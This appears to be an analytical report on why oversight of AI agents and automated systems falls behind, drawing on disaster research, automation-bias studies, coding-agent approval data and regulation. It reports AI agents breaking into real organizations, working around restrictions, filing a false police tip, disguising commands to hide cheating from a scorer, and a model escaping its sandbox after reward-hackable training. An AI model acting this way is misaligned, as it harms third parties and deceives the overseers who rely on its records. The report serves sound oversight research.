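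Similar experiments made a result from July less reassuring. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic had taken this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when researchers restarted that model during the incident, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

An incident can take much longer to understand than to find. Anthropic found the first three incidents within two days but took more than a month longer to revise its account of their causes. If it had kept its first explanation, it might have fixed the sandbox without changing the model's behavior. The new explanation is not final, because Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in the model's training and has not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

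### A false tip to the police

Some unintended actions happened outside hacking evaluations. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled out a form saying it might have information about a case.

The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam label kept the tip from misleading investigators, but it also made people less likely to ask where the tip had come from.

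Anthropic called 81 days after the false tip. Fortune does not report when Anthropic itself found the submission, so the company could have discovered it earlier and spent the remaining time investigating or deciding whom to tell.

Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in a report on unintended actions by its models. In another case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around restrictions when it could not complete a task as given. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

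Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could not have ruled out smaller incidents like these. The company had reported only that it found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins, and a false tip is much less serious than stealing a company's data.

### Who noticed first?

| Incident | First to notice | What led to the discovery | Time until the AI company recognized it |
|---|---|---|---|
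| OpenAI agents use the internet without permission, May | A team at OpenAI | The team observed an agent's activity | Noticed within days, but leaders of the July response did not know its significance |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Security alerts sorted by AI | 9 days |
| Claude breaks into three organizations, April or later | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
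| Claude breaks into further systems, January | Anthropic | Collecting transcripts for METR | 6 to 8 months |
| Claude sends a false police tip, July | Anthropic | Not reported | At most 81 days |

Hugging Face was the only outside victim known to have noticed an attack before the AI company told it. That attack was also by far the largest. Agents ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. The smaller break-ins by Claude left fewer traces, and victims may be least likely to notice break-ins that small.

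The AI companies had better evidence than their victims. Anthropic's transcripts recorded what Claude did and the reasons it gave, and they were available for months before anyone searched them for break-ins. If Anthropic had run its July search every week, it would have found within about a week any incident the search could recognize. Such searches cost far less than training a leading model. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing for its six days of work at OpenAI, which included experiments as well as reading transcripts.

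A search also depends on accurate records, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify theirs. They looked for ways to hide cheating from an automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents ran one command but made it look as if they had run another. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in changing a transcript afterward but could not rule out that one had.

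## Why does oversight fall behind?

Sociologists developed the main theories of why organizations miss their own failures by studying accidents that had nothing to do with autonomous systems, such as the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor and the loss of two space shuttles. They worked out who had known what before each accident, and when. Applied to trading firms, benefits agencies, platforms and AI companies, some of these theories explain why nobody noticed a fault, and others explain why people who had noticed it did not stop the system.

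### Warnings that did not fit

In 1976, Barry Turner, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, published an analysis of public inquiries into three disasters. He found an "incubation period" of several years before each one. During that time, events that contradicted the organization's beliefs about its hazards piled up, but people overlooked or misunderstood them. Then a single event exposed the hidden problems. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists his reasons for these failures, including rigid beliefs, a "decoy" problem that distracts from a larger one, and a habit of dismissing complaints from outsiders.

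Turner thought that any organization will have some of this blindness, because people coordinate partly by agreeing to neglect the same things. If he was right, an extra reviewer who shares everyone else's assumptions will catch little that the others miss.

The theory fits Anthropic's break-ins well. Staff believed that the evaluation machines were offline, so for months they had no reason to search the transcripts for attacks on real companies. The theory also fits Knight Capital's dormant defect and unread emails. But analysts partly choose when an incubation period starts, as a discussion in the newsletter ccrm90 points out. Knight's could start in 2003, 2005 or 2012.

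Turner's incubation period includes only events that people missed or misperceived, so it cannot explain what happens after someone recognizes a warning, as Robodebt's lawyers did when they understood the problem with averaging before the scheme began. Tombs (1990) quotes a broader formulation of Turner's, that people who could act on the relevant information do not get it in time and in a usable form. That covers Robodebt too, but it also covers almost any failure and doesn't explain what held the information back.

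### When there is no time to understand

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and more than half of its core melted. Four failures had combined, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made the accident worse when they followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling.

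The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes these accidents to two properties of the systems. They are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, so each failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene.

Knight Capital's 45-minute failure is the closest match among the trading cases. Its staff misread the fault and, like the reactor's operators, took a sensible step that made it worse. But Perrow reserves the term "system accident" for cases in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, and he regards most accidents as preventable. Knight had no second check on its installation and no limit connected to its orders, so by that standard its failure was preventable. Tight coupling explains why staff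 could not understand the failure in time to prevent large losses, but not why the firm lacked those controls.

Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems fits benefits agencies poorly. He classes welfare agencies as complex but loosely coupled, meaning that they can delay a step or do it another way. Officials running Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, had years in which they could have paused it.

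Loose coupling causes a different delay, which *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) traces through the nuclear industry. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and the operators found the stuck valve before it did any damage. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with similar equipment. The memo went to a manager in customer service, who did not answer for months. When a colleague asked about it at the water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. The colleague was unsure what that meant and let the matter drop. The manufacturer sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island.

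OpenAI's early warning stalled in a similar way. One team saw the agents' message board in May, but the leaders of the July response did not know how important it was. Perrow doubted that closer connections would solve the problem, because each part of the industry would then receive more signals from the others than it could handle. The US nuclear regulator was already receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and had no workable way to analyze them.

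### How anomalies become routine

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Cold weather had impaired the O-ring seals in one of its booster rockets, and engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) summarizes a study of how NASA had come to accept that damage. The study drew on more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors.

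Each time the engineers found damage, they first treated it as an increased risk. Then they looked for a cause, made a repair, calculated that the seals could tolerate more damage, and classified the risk as acceptable. That decision became the starting point for judging the next anomaly. Most flights returned with no damage to the boosters, which seemed to confirm that the repairs worked. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. The people involved broke no rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

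In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. In a NASA history volume (2006), Vaughan found the same process, with two differences. NASA began accepting damaged seals after the second shuttle flight, but it had expected damage to the heat-protection tiles since the design stage and so regarded it as routine maintenance even before the first launch. Engineers had also written worried memos about the seals but none about the foam, so investigators who looked only for memos would have found no warning.

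Citigroup's traders may also have come to treat warnings as routine. OpenAI's decision to let its evaluation continue on June 27 may be another example. OpenAI's staff had reason to expect a hacking test to set off alarms, just as NASA's engineers expected every shuttle to come back with some damage. But normalization takes repeated decisions, and OpenAI has published too little about its reasoning to show whether it had made a series of them.

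Vaughan argues that nobody outside the engineering team stepped in because of "structural secrecy," which is the way an organization's ordinary structure keeps people in one part from knowing what goes on in another. NASA had safety panels, and before each launch it had outsiders challenge the engineers' analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so these reviewers relied on briefings and could question only what the team presented. Rules meant to spread information produced so much paperwork that much of it went unread.

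Structural secrecy does not require anyone to hide anything. It explains why OpenAI's response leaders were uninformed, and perhaps why Meta's alert about the police cartoon went to engineers who did not judge content. At AXA Rosenberg, however, the chairman told staff to keep quiet, so structural secrecy does not explain that case.

### Fewer people in a position to notice

A caseworker who calls a student may learn that the student's job started only in January. When software makes the decision instead, the first person to notice a mistake is often the one it harms. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch agencies came to let software make such decisions.

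Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the students and sometimes called to ask how they were doing. Computers gradually took over the work from the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. In the 1990s, cameras and computers also replaced the judgment of police officers and prosecutors in traffic fines. The agency that collected the fines at first left its telephone number off the notices, as Robodebt's letters later did.

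Bovens and Zouridis were mainly concerned with who controls the designers, whose interpretation of a law applies to everyone. The designers of the student finance system, for example, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected. The same change can also make errors harder to discover, because designers do not handle individual cases and may never meet the person whose circumstances they overlooked.

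The loss of caseworkers can explain why nobody notices a fault. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, automated its fraud findings partly to cut jobs, and many of the accused learned of the accusation too late to object. Keeping staff involved might have helped less than the theory suggests, since the agency later reversed 44% of the findings in which they had taken part. The loss of caseworkers also doesn't explain why an organization ignores people who do notice a fault, as happened in Robodebt, where both the remaining staff and the public noticed the errors early.

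### Output that grows faster than checking

An organization can multiply its automated decisions by buying more computing power, but it must hire and train more staff to keep checking the same share of them. If it doesn't, the damage grows, and the organization may not see this in its own measurements of delay.

The earlier sampling formula assumed that reviewers read a fixed share of decisions. Suppose instead that they can read only c decisions a day, however many the system makes. The average wait for the first catch is then 1/(c·p·d) days, where p is again the error rate and d the hit rate, and it does not depend on the system's daily volume, n. But by the time of the first catch the system has made, on average,

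n / (c·d)

wrong decisions. With 100 decisions read a day and a hit rate of 60%, that is about 167 wrong decisions for a system that makes 10,000 a day and 1,667 for one that makes 100,000. The wait in days is the same in both cases, so a manager who tracked only the discovery lag would see no change while the number of people harmed rose tenfold.

When monitors raise flags faster than staff can resolve them, the wait for review keeps growing. If monitors raise 100 flags a week and staff can resolve 80, then 200 are waiting after ten weeks, and the newest will wait two and a half weeks. After a year, 1,040 are waiting and the delay is 13 weeks. Staff can catch up only if they work faster, the monitors raise fewer flags, or new work stops arriving.

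In spring 2026 Anthropic stopped the flow of training environments, the practice tasks that reward its models for success. Its models learn partly from these tasks, and a model may learn to cheat if a task is impossible or has a loophole. Anthropic had automated the review of its environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one the software flagged. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were appearing faster than staff could remove or fix them. It also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

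In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from loopholes to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repair.

Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed cheating, to find out what such flaws can lead to. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

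The freeze missed some flaws because the monitors didn't detect them or, in some cases, because human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers were overworked. It also overlooked evaluations in its wider security effort that spring, and one of Claude's break-ins happened in the same month as the freeze.

Checking can also grow with computing power if software does it, as when Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts later that year. But the mismatch remains wherever a person has to decide what a flag means, and the reviewing software can share the blind spots of the system it checks.

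### Reasons not to stop, and not to know

Sometimes the people who can stop a system know enough but have little to gain by stopping it. Suppose they think a fault is real with probability q. Letting it run would cause harm H, of which they would bear a share b, and stopping the system would cost them C. If they consider only their own costs, they will stop it when

q·b·H > C.

Suppose a fault would cause $10 million in harm and stopping the system would cost $1 million. Someone who bears all the harm should stop the system once the probability of a fault exceeds 10%. Someone who bears a fifth of the harm will wait until the probability exceeds 50%, and someone who bears a tenth or less will gain nothing by stopping, even when certain of a fault.

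Perrow calls the transfer of losses to the public the "socialization of risk." One large reinsurance company found that it could earn more by moving customers' premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully. It cut the number of property inspectors and encouraged the rest to accept risky properties. The currency profits more than covered the extra claims, while the public lived with more fires and explosions.

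Robodebt's officials did not have to pay any of the false debts, and the government was counting on the savings. At AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, clients bore the losses. But incentives don't fully explain why oversight falls behind, because Knight Capital stood to bear its own losses and still did not check its other systems after an expensive error in 2011.

If learning about a fault would oblige people to act, they also have a reason not to learn about it. The sociologist Linsey McGoey has studied this "strategic ignorance," in which people use not knowing to avoid responsibility. The royal commission's findings about Robodebt, where legal advice was halted and a consultants' report went undelivered, fit this description.

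Strategic ignorance and structural secrecy can look the same from outside, since in both cases the people in charge do not know about the problem. After the *Challenger* accident, many people assumed that NASA's managers had deliberately concealed the danger, but Vaughan's archival research showed otherwise. The commission on Robodebt had similar access to records and reached the opposite conclusion about several officials. No inquiry has published comparable records on Michigan's managers or OpenAI's on-call staff, so it is too early to say which explanation applies to them.

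### How clear were the warnings?

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how easily others could have foreseen it. Turner therefore warned against judging decision-makers too harshly, and Perrow considered warnings that make sense only afterward typical of normal accidents.

The effect can be large. Suppose one of the 2,000 reports the nuclear regulator receives each year described the fault behind the next serious accident, and an analyst would flag such a report 90% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. The analyst would flag about 100 harmless reports a year, so each flagged report would have less than a 1% chance of being the important one. After an accident, though, investigators go straight to the report that mattered.

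Perrow points out that investigators also rarely look at organizations that had the same weaknesses but no accident. Nobody has counted the trading firms that missed a server during an update, ignored automatic emails and lost nothing. Without that number, researchers can't tell how strongly those mistakes predict a disaster.

An organization has a weaker case for saying a problem was clear only in hindsight when someone identified it at the time. Citigroup's auditors described the danger of unmonitored warnings almost two years before the erroneous sale, and Robodebt's lawyers identified the legal flaw before the scheme began. In such cases the organization had already picked out the important warning from the others and only had to act on it.

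Another objection is that some organizations find errors early. Researchers who have studied operations such as nuclear power plants call these high-reliability organizations. The NASA volume summarizes the work of political scientist Todd La Porte, who found that they have strong technical skills and strict quality checks, let people close to the work make decisions, and reward staff who report errors, without blaming anyone for them. Outside watchdogs help keep them that way. At Human Services, by contrast, staff reported Robodebt's errors and the department publicly denied them.

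Scholars dispute how far this research refutes the pessimists. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defense system and found high-reliability theory inadequate, though Perrow is not a neutral judge of a theory that rivals his own. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) observes that failure often surprises organizations that consider themselves committed to high reliability. La Porte acknowledged that researchers know least about how to keep up these habits for decades. The research does show that some hazardous organizations can avoid long delays. But staff at a nuclear plant may be among the first people an error hurts, which gives them a reason for vigilance that a benefits agency or a fund manager lacks.

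### Were people better at finding their own mistakes?

Human decisions can go wrong for just as long as those of autonomous systems. NASA's staff accepted damage from foam between the first shuttle flight in 1981 and the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

The Dutch grant officials knew their students, but their decisions could also be arbitrary. One student received less money because she was a girl and could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for college. Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions improves greatly when software fully supports them.

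Nobody can fairly compare how long errors last in manual and automated systems, because manual errors leave fewer records. The file on a small grant may omit the detail that would reveal a mistake. Different officials also make different mistakes, so a reviewer could read many files without finding a pattern. Software tends to repeat the same mistake, and someone who has found it once can often search the records for every other case. If someone checks, errors in an autonomous system should therefore be easier to find than errors made by caseworkers.

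The clearest disadvantage of automation is the number of people a fault can affect before it is corrected. Robodebt handled about as many cases in a week as officers had reviewed in a year, so a fault left uncorrected for a week could affect as many people as one that had previously lasted a year.

### A different explanation for each delay

| Delay | Explanation that fits best | Example |
|---|---|---|
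| From the action to the first signal | A shared belief that the failure cannot happen, so nobody sets up a check for it | Anthropic's supposedly offline machines |
| From the signal to the first person who notices | Too few people for the volume of decisions or alarms | Michigan's computer-only fraud findings |
| From that person to someone with authority | Structural secrecy, or strategic ignorance where leaders avoid being told | OpenAI's message board; Robodebt's legal advice |
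| From someone with authority seeing the signal to accepting that something is wrong | Normalization of deviance | NASA's damaged seals |
| From recognition to the stop | Tight coupling in fast systems, incentives in slow ones | Knight Capital; AXA Rosenberg |
| From the stop to repair | Incentives, because the people waiting for repair bear the cost | Michigan's refunds |

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If OpenAI's on-call staff took the June alarm for a normal part of a hacking test, the company needs a clearer way to tell an attack inside the test from one outside it. If they suspected a real problem but were reluctant to interrupt an expensive evaluation, a clearer alarm would change little, and the company would have to make stopping easier for the person who decides.

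## Does human review find errors sooner?

When an autonomous system fails, organizations often respond by having people check its work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that checking is the job automation leaves people least able to do.

Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, whose designers automated what they could because they considered operators unreliable. The operators kept the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one occurred. But after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand also lose the skill and the up-to-date knowledge they need to judge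 a fault.

Companies usually install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. An operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that the operator has "an impossible task" if the computer is there because human judgment was not good enough.

Not all of this applies to someone who reviews benefit decisions or an agent's transcripts. That reviewer can take a break, spend an hour on one file and look up what the software did. The loss of skill still applies, since an official who has not calculated a benefit by hand for years may not notice that the computer's figure is wrong.

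### Before, after, or once a year

| Type of review | What the reviewer sees | Time available | What the reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | One proposed action, often a bare command | Seconds, while the system waits | Can block that action |
| Review of a sample afterwards | A finished decision and its file, or an agent's transcript | Minutes or hours per case, often days after the action | Can reverse that decision and report a pattern |
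| Periodic internal audit | The system's rules, controls and logs | Weeks, perhaps once a year | Can recommend changes to senior managers |

Requiring a person to approve actions in advance is the only form of review that can find an error before it does harm, so in theory it removes discovery lag. But if the person approves without reading, the system in practice acts alone, and the organization has a record that somebody agreed.

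Reviewing afterwards gives people more time, but a finished product may not show what an agent did to produce it. For example, an agent can read a password file and still deliver clean code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people must judge agents' actions while the agents are running, but that would bring back the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge considered humanly impossible. Transcripts can show those actions afterwards if someone reads them, but Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts before its break-ins came to light.

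### When the machine's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the machine raised no alert.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on the first kind of mistake. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions but still rated only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

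That gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that separated the two effects. Correct advice greatly improved diagnoses, and wrong advice made them significantly worse than the baseline.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult it. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that each doctor diagnosed six cases. The group that received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT scored 84.9%, while the group that received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, accuracy in those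 cases was about 23 percentage points lower.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favorable view of AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, unlike in experiments that find people defer too much. The experiment did not test whether people miss errors when the machine gives no warning, which is the situation most reviewers face. But it suggests that making reviewers more suspicious is not enough, because they may reject more good decisions.

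### Approving what coding agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this review. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced one approval request with a command that looked clearly dangerous but would do nothing if approved. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

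The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most approvals with a classifier that blocks actions it flags as dangerous. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

The human testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding them to the classifier would have achieved little. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too, so a second check can add less than its own hit rate suggests.

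The classifier has done worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company warned against replacing careful human review with it for important infrastructure.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. A plan explains what the agent intends to do, whereas a single command may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, though approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The paper found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported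 problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge.

In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative, and the survey cannot show why knowing of these problems did not make developers more careful. Developers who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

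In usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions one by one than new users but interrupted it more often. Blockchain News reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, an increase that The Decoder regarded as small.

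The change doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users are more alert. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) adds that part of the shift may come from users changing a default setting they never wanted. The figures also don't show how many errors the interruptions caught, or how soon.

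Users who look for errors only when they see a sign of trouble will miss errors that show no sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes passed the checks despite containing a defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic tests that could not expose the problem or misread evidence that did expose it.

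Better displays may speed up review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### When reviewers dismiss a correct warning

Software can read everything and pass only suspicious cases to people, but those people can still make the wrong decision. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags, which left flawed training environments in use longer than necessary. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise.

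These delays are hard to see from outside the review team because the organization records a review as complete once a person has looked at the signal. The share of faults the organization finds is the share the monitor flags multiplied by the share of those flags that reviewers uphold. If a monitor flags 90% of faults and reviewers uphold 70% of the correct flags, the organization finds 63%. Buying a monitor that flags 95% would raise this to about 67%, while getting reviewers to uphold 90% would raise it to 81%.

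An organization can check whether reviewers are dismissing correct flags by having a second person re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags without knowing the first decision. Anthropic has not said how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed, so it is unclear how much of the delay these dismissals caused.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organization can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss from the number they catch. Airport security services address this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener reports the weapon, then reveals that it was a test. Because the organization knows how many errors it planted, it can calculate the share that reviewers catch. This hit rate is d in the sampling formula. Anthropic's dangerous command was a planted error of this kind.

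The first use of a measured hit rate is to correct the error count. If reviewers find two wrong decisions in a sample of 1,000, the system's error rate appears to be 0.2%. But if they catch only 13.6% of wrong decisions, the sample probably contained about 15, and the error rate is closer to 1.5%.

The organization can then choose a sample size. Let M be the number of wrong decisions it will tolerate before it wants a 95% chance of having caught at least one. If reviewers look at a random share s of all decisions, each wrong one has a probability s·d of being in the sample and being recognized. The chance that reviewers miss all M is (1 − s·d)ᴹ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

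s = 3 / (M·d).

For a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and an organization that tolerates 500 wrong ones, the formula gives these samples:

| Hit rate | Share reviewed | Reviews a day | Staff time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 13.6% | 4.4% | 440 | 22 hours |
| 5% | 12% | 1,200 | 60 hours |

The two lower hit rates come from Anthropic's test. A reviewer with a full file and three minutes should do better than a developer clicking through requests, but an organization that assumed a 60% hit rate without measuring it could be reviewing far too little.

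Giving the same reviewers more cases may not help much. At the rates in Anthropic's test, reviewers would catch about as many problems in 50 requests read late in a session as in 15 read at the start. Shorter shifts could therefore be cheaper than a larger sample.

The test needs enough planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. A cautious organization would plan for 46% and review about 130 decisions a day instead of 100.

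Planted errors also resemble faults people have already thought of, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of unexpected faults. The programming experiment suggests including errors that pass automatic checks as well as obvious ones. If reviewers see planted errors much more often than real ones, they may look harder than usual, which would inflate the measured detection rate.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organization can probably avoid most of this problem by planting errors only among the cases for review and telling reviewers afterwards which ones were tests. It also has to keep the planted cases out of real decisions, so that nobody receives a false debt notice from a test.

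### What an audit can find

Even a perfect reviewer of individual decisions would not notice a missing safeguard that no decision has yet needed. Internal auditors can, because they examine the controls themselves. Citigroup's auditors did this before the erroneous sale, but their warning did not prevent it.

Audits are slow, however. If faults begin at random times, audits take place every T months, and each audit finds a given fault with probability a, the average wait is

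T × (1/a − 1/2) months.

Annual audits that find every fault detect a fault six months after it appears, on average. If each audit finds only half of the faults present, the average delay is 18 months. Companies seldom publish their internal audits, so outsiders can rarely estimate what share of faults the audits find. Auditors also usually lack the authority to fix what they find.

### Does requiring a reviewer make faulty systems acceptable?

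Many governments require human oversight without asking for evidence that it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasize the discretion of officials, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, as when US judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them. No policy that calls for meaningful involvement defines it precisely. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

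Green also concludes from this that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. A faulty system becomes easier to adopt if a person is nominally in charge, and that person takes the blame when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Michigan's fraud findings offer some support for this argument, since many were wrong even when staff had taken part.

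Green proposes that agencies justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight of it, with evidence that the oversight works, and get public approval before using either. Agencies could gather some of that evidence by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors.

Others accept much of the evidence but specify conditions under which oversight can work. Gaube and colleagues, for example, require understanding and control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions from research on human control. The system's behavior must respond to people's reasons, and it must be possible to trace that behavior to someone who understood the system and could influence it. The book treats oversight as a problem of organizational design first and interface design second. Green also allows that oversight could improve, for example if people made a preliminary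 decision before seeing the machine's, and cites a study of child welfare screening in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The conditions are sensible, but an organization can meet them and still miss most errors. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse a clearly dangerous command, but 86% approved it. Green's demand for evidence is therefore the stronger safeguard, because testing the whole arrangement would reveal that people were not paying attention.

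According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, although the 2025 trial suggests that AI training alone does not prevent it. When a system identifies people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm the match, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

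As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they take effect on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A benefits agency that introduces an AI system in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before Article 14 applies. Fixed rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's averaging, probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

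## Which alarms and automatic stops act fast enough?

How quickly a stop must act depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a trading firm can survive a loss of $50 million. If it loses about $10 million a minute, as Knight Capital did, it has five minutes to notice the fault, reach someone with authority and stop the system. A benefits agency that wrongly bills 50 people a day, and could repay 500 without much trouble, has ten days. The agency has time for a person to work out what is wrong, but the trading firm needs controls that act before anyone understands the fault.

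Securities regulators have written the most detailed rules for such controls. The SEC adopted the main US one, the market access rule, in November 2010 for brokers that connect to an exchange. Its EU counterpart, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), covers firms that trade by algorithm.

### Checks before an action takes effect

A check that runs before an action can block a bad action before anyone notices it. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), brokers must keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control," with few exceptions,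 so a customer cannot raise its own limit.

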